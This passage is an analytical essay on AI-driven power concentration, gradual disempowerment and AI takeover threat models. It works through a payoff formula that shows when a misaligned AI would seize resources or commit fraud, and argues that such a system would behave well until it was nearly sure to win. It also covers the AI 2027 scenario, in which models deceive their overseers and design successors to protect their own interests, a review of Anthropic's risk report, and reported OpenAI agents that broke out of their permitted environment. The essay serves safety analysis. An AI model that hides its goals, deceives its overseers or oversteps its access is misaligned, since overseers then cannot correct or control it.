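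Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that independent auditors check AI systems for hidden loyalties and that several separate groups have access to the best models. Human soldiers can refuse orders, which protects against coups, and these measures would deliberately recreate that protection.

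### Rule by a few people or by nobody

In a coup, or in Carvalho's worst case, a few people rule through machines. Kulveit and colleagues also consider an outcome in which no person rules, because presidents and chief executives have lost control along with everybody else. These outcomes need different remedies. A small group of rulers can quarrel or change their minds, although Forethought warns that AI systems might keep them in power indefinitely. If nobody rules, there is nobody to persuade or overthrow, so prevention means restraining the competition that pushes each institution to hand over more decisions to machines.

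Davidson thinks that rule by a few is much more likely than everyone losing power. The leading states and AI companies answer to perhaps a few dozen people. If AI does what they want, each of them could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a way to stop it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The estimate comes from what he calls very rough notes, but his reasoning is sensible, since a few players who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep an agreement.

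He also describes a scenario that counts against his own view, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In it, there are about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that don't seek power but are slightly misaligned. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. They come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend some resources on aims of their own. Those who object use AI less and fall behind, so their share of the world shrinks.

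Protecting against a coup can make it more likely that people lose control of the army. Military AI that refuses a president's illegal orders makes a coup harder, but if nobody can change its instructions, no person controls the army. It is probably safest to let people change the instructions, but only with the consent of many of them, such as through a vote in parliament followed by a court's approval.

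### Ways to keep human influence

Voters could act before they lose their leverage. Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from better AI than exists now. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls AI more tightly. Disempowerment therefore looks unlikely to proceed uniformly worldwide. The kings of England also lost their power visibly, through a civil war and a revolution.

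People who notice they are losing power don't always regain it. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, while the screenwriters had some bargaining power because studios still needed scripts. Voters have the most leverage before the harm is obvious, when they have the least reason to use it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence over the economy, politics and culture, and deciding in advance what would count as a warning. That could help voters act in time, but there is no agreed way to measure influence.

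Well-aligned AI could also defend people. Davidson imagines everyone having an AI system that represents their political interests. Such a system could read every bill and explain who gains from it. He adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so they might be better off leaving some decisions to aligned AI. These benefits depend heavily on who supplies the systems, since a government might keep the best ones for its own use. Even with good advice, a citizen could know exactly what the government was doing and still have no way to stop it.

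Broad ownership could replace wages more directly. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if the systems earned wages, competition between copies might keep their wages low, or governments could tax those wages. In the budget example, profits before tax are 85, so if citizens held equal shares in half of the AI firms, they would together receive 42.5 before tax, nearly three times their wages.

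Shares can replace the income people get from work better than they can replace the power it gives them. Workers can reduce production by staying at home, but shareholders who sell only pass their shares to someone else. Shareholders can vote, though small shareholders have to organise to have much influence. People who lose their savings today can still work, but if the jobs had gone, people who lost their shares would have nothing to fall back on. Broad ownership would therefore protect people best if the shares carried votes and could not be sold, and it would still need courts willing to enforce it.

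### What a fast explosion would change

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that even a gradual process might take only a few years. In the budget example, labour's share of output halves twice. A country with four-year terms would hold about five elections during that change if each halving took ten years, but might hold none if each took one year. Davidson's advice to deal with problems as they emerge suits the slow case much better, especially since laws take years to pass.

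Speed also affects who ends up in charge. Forethought warns that a fast explosion could give one company's leaders, or the government that controls it, exclusive access to the strongest AI. If progress is slow, more companies and countries are likely to keep up, and there is more time for competition to leave nobody in charge. A fast explosion therefore probably makes rule by a few people more likely relative to rule by nobody.

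If software improved quickly but other technology did not, some workers would lose their leverage before others. Programmers, analysts and many officials could become replaceable within a year or two, while electricians, miners and chip workers could still strike against a government that ignored everyone else. Their strikes would offer little protection if the government could already use machines to break up picket lines.

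People may also react before any of this happens. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, whether or not the AI arrives. He compares it to a bank run, in which depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail. Workers who expected to lose their leverage might strike while they still had it, and voters might demand a share of AI firms. Leaders who expected a rival to seize power might try to do so first.

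## When AI systems could take resources by force or fraud

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system obeyed the law. A misaligned system could also break the law, for example by stealing money, taking over other people's computers or deceiving the officials who supervise it. If it kept what it took, it would control resources independently, even though no one had granted it property or legal status.

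The argument that an AI system might do this has three premises:

1. The system pursues goals that conflict with human control.
2. It is capable enough to prevail against whoever resists.
3. It would gain more by seizing resources than by cooperating.

The first premise could hold even for a system that doesn't hate people. A system that aimed to do as much research as possible could use nearly every chip and power station in the world, and anyone able to switch it off or give it other work would be in its way. But many misaligned systems would have no use for such resources. Chan and colleagues note that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A system might do all of this just to finish the task at hand, so this behavior is only weak evidence of goals that would make seizing resources worthwhile.

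### When seizure pays

The third premise depends on the second, because an attempt that will probably fail may be worth less than continued cooperation. A simple formula with invented numbers illustrates this dependence, but it doesn't estimate anything about a real system.

Let T be the value of cooperating, V the value of a successful seizure, L the loss from a failed one, and p the chance of success. An attempt is worth p · V − (1 − p) · L on average. This is more than T if

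p > (T + L)/(V + L)

With T = 30, L = 20 and V = 100, p must exceed 50/120, or about 0.42. Harsher consequences raise the threshold, to 0.65 when L = 100, but they don't deter a system that expects people to delete it anyway. If L is 20 and cooperating leads to the same loss, T is −20 and any chance of success is enough. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems rights works by raising T.

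The formula assumes that the system acts as a single agent with stable goals, knows all four numbers, cares only about the average result and chooses once. Thousands of copies of a model might not share a plan. A system might also overestimate its chances and make an attempt that was likely to fail, though a failed attempt would at least warn people.

The most important assumption is that the system chooses only once. Suppose p is 0.5 today and will be 0.9 in a year. Seizing now is worth 40, more than the 30 from cooperating, but seizing in a year is worth 88. If being replaced would leave the system with −20, it should wait unless it puts the chance of being replaced during the year above about 44%. So a system that expects to stay in place has reason to behave well until it is nearly certain to win, and people could not tell it from a system with no such plan by its good behaviour.

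AI companies replace their models every few months, which gives a misaligned system a reason to act early, even though an early attempt is more likely to fail. The system could avoid this problem by passing its goals on to later models. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

Fraud usually involves smaller gains than an open seizure, but the same formula applies. Suppose a system gets 30 by cooperating and 31 if it also commits a fraud that nobody notices. If discovery means shutdown and a payoff of −20, the fraud is worthwhile only if the chance of escaping notice is above 98%. If the operators treat the fraud as a software fault and leave the system with 29, the chance only has to be above 50%. Responding mildly to small deceptions therefore makes them much more attractive, and it wastes the best chance to notice a pattern. If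 a system committed fifty frauds, each with a 99% chance of escaping notice, there would still be about a 40% chance that people would discover at least one.

### How speed changes the odds

A fast intelligence explosion could raise p by strengthening an AI system before its opponents can adapt. Suppose, again for illustration, that its chance of success equals its share of both sides' combined strength. If the system starts with a strength of 1 and people have 9, p is 0.1. If people's strength stays the same, p passes 0.42 before the system's third doubling. That takes under ten months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, the current figure for METR's time horizon, and more than five years if each takes two years. (The length of task a model can complete is a poor measure of its strength in a conflict, so only the contrast between the two cases matters.)

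If people's defences double just as often, p stays at 0.1 however fast both sides improve. So speed is dangerous only if the defences fall behind. Chan and colleagues suggest they might, because people could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find problems as they do less of the AI research themselves, and because recent generations of AI systems have already become harder to oversee. Some defences also need slow physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

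In cybersecurity, by contrast, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI systems. AI might also become superhuman in a few areas, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general, and it could accelerate safety research. So p may not rise with every improvement in AI. But defenders would need AI systems they could trust, and one of the systems they relied on might be misaligned.

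### Seizing an economy that still needs people

A stolen data centre is worth little if the technicians who run it leave. If reliance on human workers halves V, the value of a successful seizure, to 50, then p, the chance of success, must exceed 50/70, or about 0.71, for seizure to be better than cooperating. If it reduces V below 30, even certain success would be worth less than cooperating. Dependence on people could therefore deter an AI system from seizing resources even if it had no respect for their rights.

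The deterrent might not last long. In the contest above, a system must become 3.5 times as strong to raise its chance of success from 0.42 to 0.71. That takes less than two doublings, or about six and a half months at 3.6 months per doubling. If AI improved slowly, the same deterrent would last for years.

Cotra replies in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could manipulate or coerce the people they need. In the example, if threats or wages recovered half of the lost value, V would be 75 and the threshold would fall to 0.53. How much a system could recover depends on how many workers it needs, since tens of millions are much harder to supervise than a few hundred. Forced workers may also do poor work or sabotage the machines. Persuasion avoids some of these problems, especially if the workers think they work for an ordinary employer.

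Cotra also concludes that a system trying to take over would probably take steps towards self-sufficiency first, and that people could watch for signs of this, such as robots or chips that nobody could remember approving. This would be more useful than waiting for open conflict, but a system that people were voluntarily making self-sufficient wouldn't need to do anything suspicious.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

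*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, is the best-known account of such a takeover. In it, an American company called OpenBrain has a system, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. In the autumn of 2027, the company's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. The government then joins the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story has different endings depending on how the committee votes.

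| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to continue | 6–4 to slow down |
| Agent-4 | Designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect its own interests | Shut down after a larger research team exposes its lies |
| Robots | A million a month by the end of 2028 | Projected to reach a million a month by mid-2028 |
| Who directs the leading AI | Nobody, although officials think they do | A committee of executives and officials |
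| Outcome | The AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | People survive and grow rich, but a tiny group controls the AI |

Two votes separate the endings. Both endings lead to superintelligence and a huge robot industry within about a year. They differ mainly in who controls the machines, and much less in how fast the machines improve or multiply.

In the race ending, the system also waits, as the formula suggests it should. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. It works through the existing political system instead and advises most senior officials. It loses very little by waiting, because starting to settle space a few years later would barely reduce the resources it could eventually reach. If waiting were worth 95 in the earlier example, an immediate attempt would be better only if p were above 0.96. Meanwhile, displaced workers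 supply the labour it needs, building factories for high salaries. *AI 2027* describes Agent-5 instructing them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Agent-5 relies mostly on deception and uses force only after machines can operate without the workers.

A good outcome in the slowdown ending depends on far more than two votes. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers and accepts a much weaker system, which speeds up AI research 20-fold instead of 70-fold but has reasoning that people can read. The researchers develop an aligned successor by January 2028. The president closes the trailing American projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. China's leading AI is also misaligned, and even in this hopeful ending it gets resources of its own, though by treaty instead of by force. America's AI gives it rights to part of the resources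 in space in exchange for its cooperation.

The scenario is not evidence that a vote would have these effects. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but they describe it as one of many possible futures and compare their task to predicting a third world war. They wrote the race ending first and added the other branch because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. The scenario is useful for showing how an oversight decision could matter when a few people have to make it quickly and the evidence is unclear.

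The committee in the story faces competitive pressure similar to that on real AI companies. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) think that no AI company can credibly slow down alone. In the story, this pressure makes the case for continuing persuasive even to people who have heard the warnings.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The group behind *AI 2027*, now called the AI Futures Project, also publishes forecasts of real AI progress, which should be treated separately from the story. In 2025 the group thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match general human ability, but its members' median estimates were somewhat later.

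In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather do research with its AI systems alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is close to Cotra's parity threshold for research. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

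Lifland and colleagues changed their views because of several kinds of evidence, most of all METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed. They calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of this by November was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues made new forecasts in several ways. Simple extrapolations mostly give dates between the second half of 2027 and mid-2028. Another method, which keeps only the runs of their old model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median date of February 2027. That early date deserves less weight, because the model's predictions had just proved badly wrong and Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion about why. Several of these forecasts also rely on METR's estimate, which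 could be well off. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, which METR wouldn't find surprising, AI's own contribution would be closer to 1.2-fold.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. This is one expert's judgement, and many others are sceptical. Forecasts of research ability support only the second premise, and only partly, because an AI that is brilliant at research could still lack the goals, money or physical means to seize anything.

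### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and severe, hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers the company's safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

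In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had proved adequate. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

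The review relies on the second of the three premises being false and leaves the first open. That is a sound reason to think the July models were safe, but it will stop holding as models become more capable, and Anthropic's have been improving unusually fast. The review was also fairly lightweight. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research, and it reached the same conclusion about risk.

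In July 2026, OpenAI agents acted outside their permitted environment and broke into Hugging Face, the clearest recent case of AI systems exceeding their permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses misalignment in training and evaluation, and difficult tasks that left the agents no safe way out. This account fits a narrow drive to complete a test at least as well as a wish for lasting power. The incident gives the first premise some support because it shows that agents can act together against their operators' limits, but it doesn't show that these agents had long-term goals.

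The incident fell far short of durable independence, which would require a system to keep running after its developer tried to stop it, secure its own computing power and money, and hold on to them for months while people were looking for it. These agents worked inside a company that could shut them down. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement, according to Fortune. Chan and colleagues treat persisting outside an operator's infrastructure as something that *more* capable AI systems might achieve.

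However, Hugging Face contained the agents' intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own internal tests. OpenAI had developed the agents and had the most direct means of stopping them, yet it was not the first to understand what was happening. The delay mattered little because another company could contain the agents, but a similar delay could matter a great deal if a system could obtain its own computers.
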